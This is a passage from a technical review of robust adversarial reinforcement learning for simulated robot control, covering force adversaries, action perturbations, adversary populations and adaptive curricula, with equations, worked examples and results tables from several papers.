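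Pinto and colleagues describe this as a way of sampling the worst trajectories, which links RARL to CVaR. The force limit takes the place of the fraction $\alpha$. Raising the limit concentrates training on worse episodes, and setting it to zero gives ordinary training. They compared RARL only with ordinary training, not with training under random pushes, so their experiments show that pushes help but not that the pushes have to be learned.

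### Changed mass and friction

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with each method. Even when tested without disturbances, the best RARL policies scored higher than the best ordinary ones on HalfCheetah (5444 against 5093) and Walker2d (5854 against 5418), and about the same on Hopper. The researchers then changed the mass of the robot's torso, the friction of the floor, or both. Ordinary policies lost much of their return when the friction changed, while RARL policies lost less. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, RARL policies also had the higher return for most combinations of mass and friction. The paper presents the mass and friction results only as graphs.

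Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) ran a stricter test in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*. They trained agents with PPO at the normal mass, then scaled the masses of two body parts separately from 0.1 to 1.9 times their original values, which gave 100 combinations. The table shows how many of these an agent could handle with a failure rate below 2 percent, averaged over seven training runs. The last row is for agents trained on random draws of the test masses.

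| Training method | Pendulum | Double pendulum | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 59.2 | 36.3 | 66.7 | 14.6 |
| RARL | 72.8 | 40.6 | 82.5 | 20.4 |
| PPO with random masses | 78.0 | 33.3 | 84.3 | 22.0 |

RARL agents trained without any changes in mass, yet they performed almost as well as agents trained on the test masses. This is good evidence that forces can substitute for modelling errors in training. On the double pendulum, RARL did better than training on random masses. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to random draws that made the pendulum top-heavy and very hard to balance. Still, the Hopper agents failed too often in about 80 of the 100 combinations.

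### Interference with the agent's actions

RARL needs a simulator in which the designer can apply forces to chosen points. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, instead let the adversary interfere with the agent's actions, so a single number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets its strength. This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one in CVaR. In their probabilistic version, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability $\alpha$:

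$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\bar{\pi}(a \mid s)$$

In their noisy version, the environment carries out a weighted average of the agent's action $a$ and the adversary's action $\bar{a}$ at every step:

$$a_{\text{executed}} = (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\bar{a}$$

Tessler and colleagues compare replacement to a sudden shove and averaging to a constant force, such as extra weight.

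The ledge shows how replacement works. Assume that crossing it takes $n$ steps and that the adversary steps off whenever it gets control. The agent reaches the other side with probability $(1-\alpha)^n$, so the ledge is worth

$$10(1-\alpha)^n - 50\left(1-(1-\alpha)^n\right) = 60(1-\alpha)^n - 50.$$

If the ledge is one step long, the detour, worth 7, is again the better route once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.05. At $\alpha = 0.01$, a five-step ledge is worth 7.06 and a six-step ledge 6.49, so the agent should take the detour if the ledge is six steps or longer. Walking carefully does not help, because the adversary replaces the agent's chosen action when it takes over. This training therefore favours routes where no single action is fatal.

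Averaging the agent's action with the adversary's can let the agent compensate. Suppose that sideways movement ranges from −1 (towards the wall) to 1 (towards the drop), and that the agent falls from a one-step ledge if it moves more than 0.15 towards the drop. At $\alpha = 0.2$, an agent that aims straight ahead moves 0.2 towards the drop in the worst case and falls. If it aims 0.1 towards the wall, it moves at most $0.8 \times (-0.1) + 0.2 = 0.12$ towards the drop and stays on the ledge.

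The two versions also differ in whether the agent needs to randomise. Under replacement, the two actions never combine, so the agent's best action doesn't depend on what the adversary does in the same step, and Tessler and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy is optimal. Under averaging, the adversary can counter a predictable action, so randomising can help. For example, suppose the agent must move more than 0.8 to either side to clear a boulder. At $\alpha = 0.1$, an agent that always moves fully right ends up at $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ and hits the boulder. If it chooses left or right with equal probability, the adversary can block only one side, so the agent gets past at least half the time.

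Tessler and colleagues also prove that, for the replacement version, alternating between the two players converges to the solution of the game if every calculation is exact. This guarantee does not extend to their neural network implementation, which is based on DDPG, an off-policy algorithm with a deterministic policy. They tested the agents with changed masses and with random actions inserted. In most environments, both versions did better than ordinary DDPG, including when nothing was perturbed. The main exception was the pole on a cart, where the replacement version did worse.

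Part of the gain in nominal return may come from exploration. On Hopper, agents trained with replacement did better than the DDPG baseline even without DDPG's usual exploration noise. When Tessler and colleagues used the adversary only in the updates and collected data without it, averaging kept most of its benefit but replacement lost its advantage. For replacement to help, the agent apparently had to experience the consequences of the substituted actions.

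Later comparisons cast doubt on the gain in nominal return. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared Tessler and colleagues' method with TD3, an improved form of DDPG. Tessler and colleagues' method had a nominal return of 705 on Ant, against 5548 for TD3, and 1461 on HalfCheetah, against 9745. The original gains may have depended partly on the weaker DDPG baseline. In Zhai and colleagues' mass test, the averaging version handled fewer combinations than ordinary PPO in three of the four tasks, although Tessler and colleagues had linked that version to errors in mass. Zhai and colleagues suggest that a disturbance at the motors may not correspond to a change of mass in a robot with several joints.

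### Calculating the worst action

Nie and colleagues propose a method that needs no second policy. Their adversary adds a change $\delta$ to the agent's action, with no component larger than $\varepsilon$. As in WocaR, an extra critic estimates the return if the worst permitted change happens at every later step:

$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')}\,Q_{\text{adv}}(s', a'+\delta)\right]$$

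The calculation is simpler than WocaR's, which must first determine which actions a false observation could cause. Here the possible actions are those within $\varepsilon$ of the chosen one, and a gradient search looks for the worst of them. Nie and colleagues prove that, if the calculations are exact, applying this equation repeatedly converges to the policy's value against the strongest adversary, and alternating it with policy updates converges to an optimal policy.

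In practice, the method trains the policy on a weighted sum of the ordinary critic and the worst-case critic. When their gradients conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other. Without this step, nominal return on Hopper fell from 3618 to 3073.

The table gives nominal return followed by the lowest average return under any attack in Nie and colleagues' main comparison. For the learned action adversary, they report whichever of Tessler and colleagues' two versions scored higher in each test.

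| Training method | Ant | Walker2d | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 5548 / 719 | 3953 / 740 | 3155 / 621 | 9745 / 2941 |
| TD3 with random action noise | 5330 / 2130 | 3830 / 1064 | 2887 / 778 | 11167 / 2902 |
| Learned action adversary | 705 / 56 | 2616 / 1070 | 2865 / 806 | 1461 / 676 |
| TD3 with worst-case critic | 6228 / 2853 | 4725 / 1172 | 3618 / 914 | 12088 / 3228 |

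The worst-case critic scores highest throughout, but random noise alone provides much of the improvement under attack, with 1411 of the 2134 points gained on Ant and 324 of the 432 on Walker2d. Random noise is less dependable than the critic, though. On HalfCheetah it gave no protection against the strongest attack, and when Nie and colleagues added it to PPO on Walker2d, the return under that attack dropped from 1319 to 899.

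The strongest attack also resembles the defence, since it picks its perturbations with a critic trained on the same equation. None of the attacks in the main comparison is a separately trained adversary policy, so a stronger attack may exist. The TD3 version collects its data with ordinary exploration noise and uses the worst actions only in its calculations.

### Displacing objects before the episode

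An adversary can also change the real state before the agent starts to act. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) studies this in Overcooked, a game in which two characters make and serve onion soup. A single policy controlled both characters. The adversary could make up to three changes to the kitchen, each of which either placed an onion or a dish on an empty counter or put onions into an empty pot. All of these changes can occur in normal play, and the agent sees the objects correctly.

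The attack chooses the changes by going through recorded games and using gradients to estimate how much each change would lower the probability of the agent's original actions. It also discards changes that the agent has often seen. The agents often stopped functioning because the kitchen looked unfamiliar, even though a misplaced onion seldom blocks anyone's way.

One might simply continue training the agent in the altered kitchens. Wang and Liu argue that this can fail because a disabled agent serves no soup and earns no reward, which leaves reinforcement learning with nothing to reinforce. Their method, Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT), therefore starts with supervised learning. It takes a recorded state $s$, adds the misplaced objects to get $\hat{s}$, and trains the new policy to act in $\hat{s}$ much as the old policy acted in $s$:

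$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_{\text{old}}^{T}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\right)\right]$$

The temperature $T$, set to 1.5, flattens the old policy's probabilities, so the new policy learns to favour the old actions without copying them exactly, since an exact copy might ignore the new objects. Further terms preserve behaviour in the original kitchen and keep the value estimates close to the old ones. The resulting policy can still earn some reward, and reinforcement learning then improves it in a mixture of original, randomly altered and adversarially altered kitchens.

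The table compares BAT with two alternatives that Wang and Liu tested. One gives the agent extra training in the normal kitchen. The other trains the agent from varied starting kitchens, with the same mixture as BAT but without the supervised stage. Each cell shows the score in the normal kitchen, then the score under attack.

| Layout | Extra training | Varied starts | BAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 342 / 37 | 312 / 221 | 373 / 197 |
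| Cross | 400 / 5 | 392 / 91 | 460 / 196 |
| Double Rings | 325 / 39 | 304 / 154 | 373 / 138 |
| Double Counters | 305 / 9 | 331 / 88 | 353 / 99 |
| Matrix | 321 / 11 | 331 / 106 | 336 / 108 |
| Clear Div. | 550 / 5 | 540 / 114 | 612 / 248 |

BAT had the highest scores in the normal kitchens. Under attack, it scored well above varied starts on two layouts, close to it on two and somewhat below it on the other two. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from training in altered kitchens. Wang and Liu did not run adversarial fine-tuning of a trained agent without the supervised stage, so their explanation of why it fails is untested, though plausible given scores as low as 5.

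RADIAL, a method designed to resist small changes in observations, scored 51 on Cross under attack and only 288 in the normal kitchen. This is another sign that robustness to one kind of perturbation carries over poorly to another.

### When the adversary wins too easily

An agent facing strong forces can encounter the same shortage of reward. Knocking a pole over is easier to learn than balancing it, so the adversary can become effective long before the agent is competent. If every episode then ends within a few steps, the agent's data contain no examples of success. Pinto and colleagues note that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the agent from completing its task, and Tessler and colleagues offer this as a possible reason for their failure on the pole and cart.

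Zhai and colleagues measured the effect by training RARL agents with force limits from 1.3 to 5.8 and repeating their mass test. On both pendulum tasks, performance collapsed once the limit passed a certain point. Performance on HalfCheetah, which is more stable, did not change significantly. On Hopper, it fluctuated without a clear trend, perhaps because a forward push endangers a forward-hopping robot more than a backward push does, so a higher force limit does not guarantee a more harmful adversary.

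Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the problem in linear-quadratic systems, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and both players' inputs, and the cost is a sum of squares. According to Zhai and colleagues' summary, an adversary that destabilises the system can leave the agent without a properly defined cost, which halts learning.

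A small invented example shows how this can happen. Let $x_t$ be the tilt of a pole, $u_t$ the agent's correction and $w_t$ the adversary's push:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + u_t + w_t, \qquad J = \sum_t \left(x_t^2 + u_t^2 - 4w_t^2\right)$$

The agent tries to lower $J$ and the adversary tries to raise it, but the last term penalizes the adversary for pushing. If the agent corrects half the tilt, $u_t = -0.5x_t$, the tilt shrinks by 30 percent per step without pushes. If the adversary pushes with $w_t = 0.3x_t$, the tilt stays constant and each step adds $(1 + 0.25 - 0.36)x_t^2 = 0.89x_t^2$ to the cost. The total grows without limit, so this policy has no finite worst-case cost for training to reduce.

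With the stronger correction $u_t = -x_t$, the adversary needs $w_t = 0.8x_t$ to keep the tilt constant. Each step then adds $(1 + 1 - 2.56)x_t^2 = -0.56x_t^2$, so the adversary loses by pushing this hard, and the worst-case cost stays finite. Both policies balance the pole without interference, but only the stronger one gives adversarial training a usable starting point. In a robot simulator, the force limit and the end of the episode keep returns finite, but with a weak starting policy the robot may still fall whatever small adjustment the policy makes.

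Trainers can weaken the adversary, let it act less often or update it less often. Tessler and colleagues updated the agent ten times for each adversary update in the version of their method where the adversary's action replaces the agent's, and giving the adversary a larger share of the updates lowered performance. Other methods adjust the adversary's strength as the agent improves.

Zhai and colleagues instead penalise both players for destabilising the system. Their method, DICARL, borrows the dissipation inequality from control theory:

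$$\mathbb{E}[F(s')] - F(s) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lambda^2 \lVert w \rVert - \lVert r \rVert\right)$$

Here $F$ is a Lyapunov function, which one can think of as energy stored in the system, $w$ is the disturbance, and $r$ is the reward signal. The constant $\lambda$ limits how strongly a disturbance may affect $r$. When a transition violates the inequality, the penalty steers the agent towards more stable behaviour and discourages the adversary from using the disturbances that caused the violation.

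In the mass test, DICARL agents handled 77.1 combinations on the pendulum, 44.1 on the double pendulum, 87.3 on HalfCheetah and 38.4 on Hopper. They handled more than RARL agents in every task, and almost twice as many on Hopper. They also tolerated larger force limits on both pendulum tasks. However, DICARL's theorem requires $F$ to lie between two positive multiples of the reward, whereas Zhai and colleagues train the network for $F$ on advantage estimates, which can be negative. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the trained system is stable.

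### Overfitting to one opponent

Even when the two sides are well matched, the agent may learn only to beat its own opponent. Pinto and colleagues expected to avoid this by letting the adversary keep learning. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) tested for the problem by swapping adversaries between training runs that differed only in the random seed. Agents trained against a single adversary had high returns against their own opponent but did very badly against those from other runs, so the returns at the end of training would not show the problem.

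Their remedy is to train the agent against a population of adversaries, drawing one at random for each episode. Agents trained against three adversaries still performed well when the researchers tested them against the adversaries from another run. The comparison slightly favours these agents, because each of their results is an average over three adversaries, which can hide a bad result against one of them.

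Averaging has a similar drawback in training, since good results against weak adversaries can make up for a bad result against a strong one. Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, therefore train only on the $k$ most harmful of $m$ adversaries:

$$\max_{\theta} \; \min_{\phi_1,\dots,\phi_m} \; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in W_k(\theta)} R(\theta, \phi_i)$$

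Here $R(\theta,\phi_i)$ is the return of agent $\theta$ against adversary $\phi_i$, and $W_k(\theta)$ contains the $k$ adversaries against which the agent gets the lowest returns. With $k = m$, the method averages over the whole population, and with $k = 1$, it considers only the worst member. Dong and colleagues prefer a value in between because the worst adversary may represent a situation that rarely occurs, and an agent trained only against it may become too cautious. In each round, their algorithm, ROLAH, estimates the agent's return against every adversary, updates the worst $k$, estimates the returns again, and trains the agent against the new worst $k$.

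Dong and colleagues also argue that a fairly small herd can approximate the strongest adversary, but their theory gives this limited support. One theorem concerns a set of adversaries that includes one close to every possible adversary. They read it as showing that about $1/\varepsilon$ adversaries suffice for an error of $\varepsilon$, but the inequality gives only a minimum size for such a set, which could be much larger. Another theorem covers randomly drawn adversaries. If each draw has a 1 percent chance of being close enough to the strongest, about 300 draws give a 95 percent chance of including one that is. With neural networks, the chance per draw may be far smaller. ROLAH trains its adversaries instead of drawing them at random, so neither theorem describes it directly.

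The experimental evidence is stronger. Dong and colleagues froze each trained agent and trained new adversaries against it, repeating this with ten random seeds. The table gives normalised returns, first without disturbance and then under the worst adversary.

| Training method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.78 / 0.42 | 0.77 / 0.16 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| RARL, one adversary | 0.79 / 0.54 | 0.72 / 0.19 | 0.84 / 0.34 |
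| Population, averaged | 0.84 / 0.70 | 0.76 / 0.24 | 0.43 / 0.34 |
| ROLAH, worst $k$ | 0.95 / 0.84 | 0.87 / 0.52 | 0.84 / 0.68 |

RARL gave almost no protection against a new adversary on HalfCheetah and none on Walker2d, which agrees with the swapping experiment. The averaged population helped most on Hopper, but on Walker2d it halved the nominal return without improving the worst case. ROLAH had the best worst-case return on all three robots, although its results on Walker2d varied widely (0.68, with a spread of 0.23). It also did better than the other methods on Hopper and HalfCheetah when the researchers changed mass and friction.

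On Hopper, a variant that updated the whole herd, rather than only the most harmful adversaries, did much worse. Its agents did not perform well even against the worst adversary from their own training.

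## Matching disturbance strength to the agent's capability

A force limit that gives a competent agent useful practice can prevent an untrained agent from learning anything. RARL nevertheless keeps the limit fixed throughout training.

The ledge shows why both extremes teach little. Suppose that the agent learns by comparing twenty attempts to cross at a time. If the wind causes a fall with probability $q$, the chance that all twenty attempts end the same way is

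$$q^{20} + (1-q)^{20}.$$

If every episode in a batch ends the same way, the agent has no difference in return to show which of its actions helped. In a batch of 20 independent episodes, each with probability $q$ of a fall, the chance of this is 82 percent at $q = 0.01$, because most batches contain no fall, and also at $q = 0.99$, because most contain no successful crossing. At $q = 0.5$ it is about two in a million. A wind that knocks the agent off half the time early in training may hardly affect it later, so the wind has to strengthen to keep the batches informative.

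*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (Liu, Kuang and Wang, 2024) reports both problems with the averaging method of Tessler and colleagues, which mixes a fixed share of the adversary's action into the agent's. Agents trained with a share of 0.01 kept the nominal return of ordinary training. Raising the share to 0.2 considerably reduced nominal return on Hopper and HalfCheetah, but in most environments the agents' return then dropped less when the robot's mass was changed. Between these values, nominal return generally declined as the share grew, though not steadily, so finding a good fixed value takes several training runs per task.

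Some disturbances are so strong that no amount of training can teach the agent to overcome them. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi et al., 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. On open ground, the agent can recover even when an adversary hides almost everything from it, but the same attack on the bridge makes crossing virtually impossible. The agent should learn to take another route if there is one, but if the bridge is the only route, the attack there has to be weak enough that crossing remains possible.

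### What to measure and what to adjust

A curriculum is a training plan that moves from easier to harder cases. The simplest kind follows a fixed schedule. Curriculum Adversarial Training (CAT), for example, increases the adversary's force linearly, regardless of how well the agent performs.

Other methods adapt the disturbance to the agent. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023) introduce quantal adversarial reinforcement learning (QARL) in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*. The adversary starts by pushing almost at random and chooses its pushes more carefully as the agent improves. Reddi and colleagues compare QARL with a "Force Curriculum" that raises the force limit instead. The DR-SPCRL method of Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), from *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, gradually allows larger changes to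 the simulator's dynamics. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, keep the limit fixed and change how much the adversary gains from pushing harder. They call this cost-to-disturbance ratio adversarial training (CoDRA).

| Method | What the trainer measures | What the trainer adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| CAT | Training time | Force limit |
| Force Curriculum | Return against the current adversary | Force limit |
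| QARL | Return against the current adversary | Randomness of the adversary's choices |
| DR-SPCRL | Worst-case value lost per unit of extra budget | Permitted change in the dynamics |
| Reward-preserving attacks | Estimated return under attacks of different sizes | Size of the attack in each state |
| A2P (Liu and colleagues) | Distance between the agent's and the adversary's actions | Adversary's share of the executed action |
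| CoDRA | Cost to the agent relative to squared force | Adversary's incentive to push harder |

Most of these methods use one disturbance strength for a whole stage of training. Reward-preserving attacks set a separate strength for each state, so they can be weak when the agent is on a ledge, for example, and strong when it is on open ground.

### A gradually more rational adversary

QARL adds entropy, a measure of randomness, to the game between agent and adversary:

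$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\nu}\; J(\pi,\nu) + \tau_{\pi} H(\pi) - \tau H(\nu)$$

Here $J$ is the agent's expected return and $H$ is entropy. Since the adversary minimises this expression, the last term rewards it for acting at random, and the temperature $\tau$ sets the size of that reward. The adversary's best response is then

$$\nu(f \mid s) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{Q(s,f)}{\tau}\right),$$

where $Q(s,f)$ is the agent's expected return if the adversary applies force $f$ in state $s$. As with VALT's soft adversary, a high temperature makes the pushes nearly random and a low one concentrates them on the most harmful. In game theory, a solution in which players favour better actions without always choosing the best is a quantal response equilibrium, which gives the method its name.

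In the earlier example, a wind causes a fall after ten consecutive pushes towards the drop. For simplicity, we assume that at every step, a push towards the drop lowers the agent's expected return by 6 points compared with a push away from it. The adversary then chooses the harmful push with probability $1/(1+e^{-6/\tau})$. When the temperature $\tau$ is very high, this probability is about 50 percent, and the chance of ten harmful pushes in a row is about 0.1 percent. At $\tau = 6$ the two probabilities are 73 and 4 percent, and at $\tau = 2$ they are 95 and 62 percent. Lowering the temperature can therefore make a fall several hundred times more likely without making any single push stronger.

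Reddi and colleagues draw temperatures from a gamma distribution $p_\omega$, whose mean starts at 0.05 in their experiments and moves towards 0.001. Both policies receive the temperature as an input. In each round, the trainer samples several temperatures, updates the adversary, updates the agent, and then shifts the distribution by solving

$$\min_{\omega} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\omega \,\|\, p_{\text{target}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\omega}[J] \ge \xi, \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\omega \,\|\, p_{\text{old}}) \le d.$$

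The first condition stops the adversary from improving if that would push the agent's return below a threshold $\xi$. The second limits how far the distribution moves in one round. The designer picks $\xi$ for each task. On Hopper it is 5, and Reddi and colleagues regard a return below that as catastrophically poor. The curriculum therefore guards against collapse but doesn't require the agent to master each level before the next.

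QARL was tested on 15 simulated control tasks with ten random seeds. Performance was measured by freezing each trained agent and training a new adversary against it. Robustness was measured by removing the adversary and changing properties such as mass and friction. The table shows the average change relative to SAC trained without an adversary. MixedNE-LD is a version of RARL that adds noise to the updates to help training escape poor solutions.

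| Training method | Performance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| RARL, fixed force limit | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| MixedNE-LD | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| CAT, force rises on a clock | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force Curriculum | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

The description of the tests suggests that the first column is return against the new adversary, although the discussion also refers to nominal return.

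The Force Curriculum row is the most informative. The method uses the same rule and measure of progress as QARL, yet it did worse than RARL's fixed limit in both columns and worse than training with no adversary. Gradually increasing the difficulty is evidently not enough by itself. One possible reason is that QARL's adversary can use its full force from the start, so the agent experiences large displacements early, before the adversary has learned to time them well. The experiments don't test this. CAT and MixedNE-LD are less direct comparisons because their adversaries interfere with the agent's actions instead of applying separate forces.

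RARL and MixedNE-LD did particularly badly at swinging up a pole on a cart when the reward was sparse. This fits the argument about the learning signal, since an adversary can easily keep the agent away from a reward it rarely reaches anyway.

In another test, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze while the adversary blew wind across part of the route. RARL converged to a policy that did not solve the task. The QARL agent learned to anchor one leg to the ground and move with the others, and it withstood wind up to four times as strong as in training. The Force Curriculum agent sometimes managed this too, but the remaining agents did not.

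### Using the marginal cost of robustness

DR-SPCRL has no adversary acting in the simulator. It considers every transition distribution $p$ whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the simulator's own distribution $p_0$ is at most $\varepsilon$, separately for each state and action. The trainer then calculates the worst case from ordinary data:

$$Q(s,a;\varepsilon) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sup_{\beta > 0}\left\{-\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p_0}\left[e^{-V(s';\varepsilon)/\beta}\right] - \beta\varepsilon\right\}$$

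The exponential gives extra weight to next states with low values. The best $\beta$ in this formula, written $\beta^*$, is a dual variable equal to the rate at which the worst-case value of the next state falls as $\varepsilon$ rises. A neural network estimates $\beta^*$.

Suppose the agent falls in 2 percent of simulated ledge crossings. A budget of 0.016 allows a worst case of 5 percent, where the ledge is worth no more than the detour. A budget of 1, the target in the experiments, allows about 43 percent.

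Satheesh and colleagues use the average dual variable $\bar\beta$ to pace the curriculum:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = \varepsilon_t - \lambda\left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\bar{\beta} + 2c\,(\varepsilon_t - \varepsilon_{\text{target}})\right)$$

The first term in the brackets lowers the budget when extra robustness would greatly reduce performance, and the second pulls it towards the target. The designer sets the strength of that pull, $c$, and the step size, $\lambda$. The average comes from data the agent collects in the unaltered simulator, although the exact derivation requires the states it would visit under the worst-case dynamics.

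A low $\beta^*$ can mean that the agent handles disturbances well, but it can also mean that the agent's worst-case value cannot fall much further. In the ledge example, $\beta^*$ falls from about 63 at a budget of 0.016 to about 17 at a budget of 1, even though the worst-case value also drops, from 7 to about −16. If every possible next state leads to a fall, they all have the same value, so $\beta^*$ is zero and the rule raises the budget for an agent that is already failing.

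Because the formula only reweights the simulator's outcomes, it cannot add a fall that the simulator never produces. If a state and action lead to exactly one next state, the permitted set contains only the original dynamics and the marginal cost is zero. Satheesh and colleagues describe MuJoCo's nominal dynamics as deterministic, so their theory, taken literally, does not explain the improvement they found. They attribute it to better exploration, and errors in the networks' estimates may also contribute.

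The improvement is broad. The experiments used PPO, DDPG and SAC agents, trained on four robots for a million steps with five seeds. The tests added random noise to the observations, randomly replaced actions, and randomly changed the physics. The table shows SAC's returns under the largest changes. The first figure in each cell is the return with each physical parameter rescaled by up to 50 percent, and the second is the return under observation noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

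| Budget during training | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Humanoid | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2192 / −294 | 849 / 151 | 130 / 189 | 502 / 59 |
| Fixed at the target | 2193 / −284 | 805 / 172 | 124 / 191 | 459 / 67 |
| Rising on a clock | 2474 / −304 | 817 / 97 | 98 / 154 | 514 / 40 |
| Random | 2131 / −285 | 1060 / 117 | 106 / 121 | 374 / 69 |
| DR-SPCRL | 2642 / 6 | 1662 / 108 | 240 / 334 | 596 / 48 |

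DR-SPCRL had the best return under changed physics on all four robots. Under heavy observation noise, it had the best return on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but did worse than both the fixed and the random budget on Walker2d and Hopper. On Humanoid, SAC with no budget scored 2718 when one action in ten was random, but only 142 when the physics changed by up to 10 percent. DR-SPCRL raised these scores to 5078 and 259, but the robot was still failing under changed physics.

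A fixed budget did more harm with PPO. On Hopper, after the smallest change in physics, the agent trained at the full budget scored 529, compared with 1083 for ordinary PPO and 1280 for DR-SPCRL. The agent trained with a random budget scored 540, so mixing in easier cases did little to help.

Satheesh and colleagues report an average gain of 24.1 percent for DR-SPCRL. The abstract gives this as the gain over fixed and heuristic schedules, but the results section gives it as the gain over the second-strongest method. All the tests use random changes, so they don't show how the agents would perform against an adversary that targets their weaknesses.

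### Preserving part of the achievable return

Reward-preserving attacks limit the damage in each state directly. Let $Q^*_{\text{nom}}(s,a)$ be the best return any policy can achieve without an attack, after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Let $Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a)$ be the best return any policy can achieve against the strongest permitted attack, and $Q^*_{\xi}(s,a)$ the best return against a particular attack $\xi$. The attack is $\alpha$-reward-preserving for that state and action if

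$$Q^*_{\xi}(s,a) \ge Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\left(Q^*_{\text{nom}}(s,a) - Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\right).$$

$\alpha$ is the share of the gap between worst and nominal return that the agent must still be able to achieve under attack. At $\alpha = 1$ the attack must not reduce the achievable return at all, and at $\alpha = 0$ any permitted attack satisfies this requirement.

Take an agent that has just stepped onto the ledge. Its nominal value is 10. If the strongest wind always blows it off, its worst value is −50. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the achievable return must be at least

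$$-50 + 0.5 \times (10 - (-50)) = -20.$$

Since the ledge is worth $10 - 60q$, the probability of a fall may be at most 0.5. However, the definition refers to the best policy for that wind, not the agent's current policy. A wind that blows a careless agent off 80 percent of the time is still allowed if an agent that stays close to the wall would fall only 40 percent of the time.

Before the agent steps onto the ledge, it can choose the detour, which is worth 7 in any wind. The worst reward-preserving wind makes the ledge worth $60\alpha - 50$, so the detour is better when $\alpha$ is below 0.95. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the agent therefore has good reason to learn the detour. If the detour did not exist, a good policy could still cross the ledge half the time in the same wind, and the agent could learn from the successes.

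The permitted set still needs limits. If the adversary could also force a return of −50 on the detour, then at $\alpha = 0.5$ the guaranteed return would be −20 on the ledge and −21.5 on the detour, so the agent would have no reason to give up the ledge. More generally, Schott and colleagues prove that if the strongest attack reduces the return of every action to the same minimum, reward-preserving attacks leave the nominal order of the actions unchanged. The agent may then learn to recover better along its usual route, but not to prefer a safer one.

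In a small grid where an adversary can alter the agent's movements, ordinary robust planning became so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the agent reached the goal while still accounting for the uncertainty.

In deep reinforcement learning the optimal policies are unknown, so the trainer substitutes a copy of the agent that follows the current policy with a delay. The procedure for choosing an attack has four steps:

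1. A critic estimates the copy's return for attacks of different sizes in the present state.
2. The trainer tries 40 sizes, from the maximum down, and finds the largest one, $\eta^*$, that preserves the required share of the copy's return.
3. It draws the actual size at random from an exponential distribution that puts 99 percent of the draws below $\eta^*$.
4. A separate gradient calculation chooses the direction of the attack.

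The average draw is about 22 percent of $\eta^*$, so the agent mostly trains well below the calculated limit, with an occasional much harder attack. Because a copy of the agent replaces the best policy, the limit now depends on what the agent can currently withstand. This suits a curriculum, but the guarantee that a share of the achievable return is preserved no longer holds exactly.

Schott and colleagues tested this version on HalfCheetah with false observations. They pre-trained a SAC agent for 20 million steps, then trained it under attack for another 30 million, with three seeds per setting. Values of $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 was best.

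Agents trained with a constant attack size resisted attacks of that size but coped much less well with clearly weaker or stronger ones. Agents trained with random sizes were robust to a wider range of attack sizes. In the main comparison, the agent with $\alpha = 0.6$ had a higher return than the agents trained with random sizes, both without an attack and at every attack size tested. With two other kinds of attack, agents trained for a particular size sometimes did slightly better at that size, but they did worse without an attack or under stronger attacks.

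The paper presents these comparisons only as graphs, and one robot with three seeds is limited evidence for a general claim. The bridge and the grid also illustrate interference with movement, which the paper does not test in its deep learning experiments and leaves for future work.

### Two simpler controls

A2P (adaptive adversarial perturbation) adjusts the adversary's share $\varepsilon$ of the executed action during training. It compares the current distance between the agent's action and the adversary's with a running average of earlier distances. According to the formula, the share rises when the two actions are closer together than usual and falls when they are further apart, although one passage in the paper describes the opposite.

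The distance between two actions is easy to calculate but is a poor measure of harm. In the earlier one-step example, the agent falls if it moves more than 0.15 towards the drop, so a movement of 0.20 is fatal and one of 0.12 is not, although they differ by only 0.08.

Liu and colleagues trained SAC agents on four robots and tested each under 121 combinations of mass and friction. They report that A2P did better than ordinary SAC and a fixed share on all four robots, and that it also did better than a random share. Most of these results appear only as heat maps and curves.

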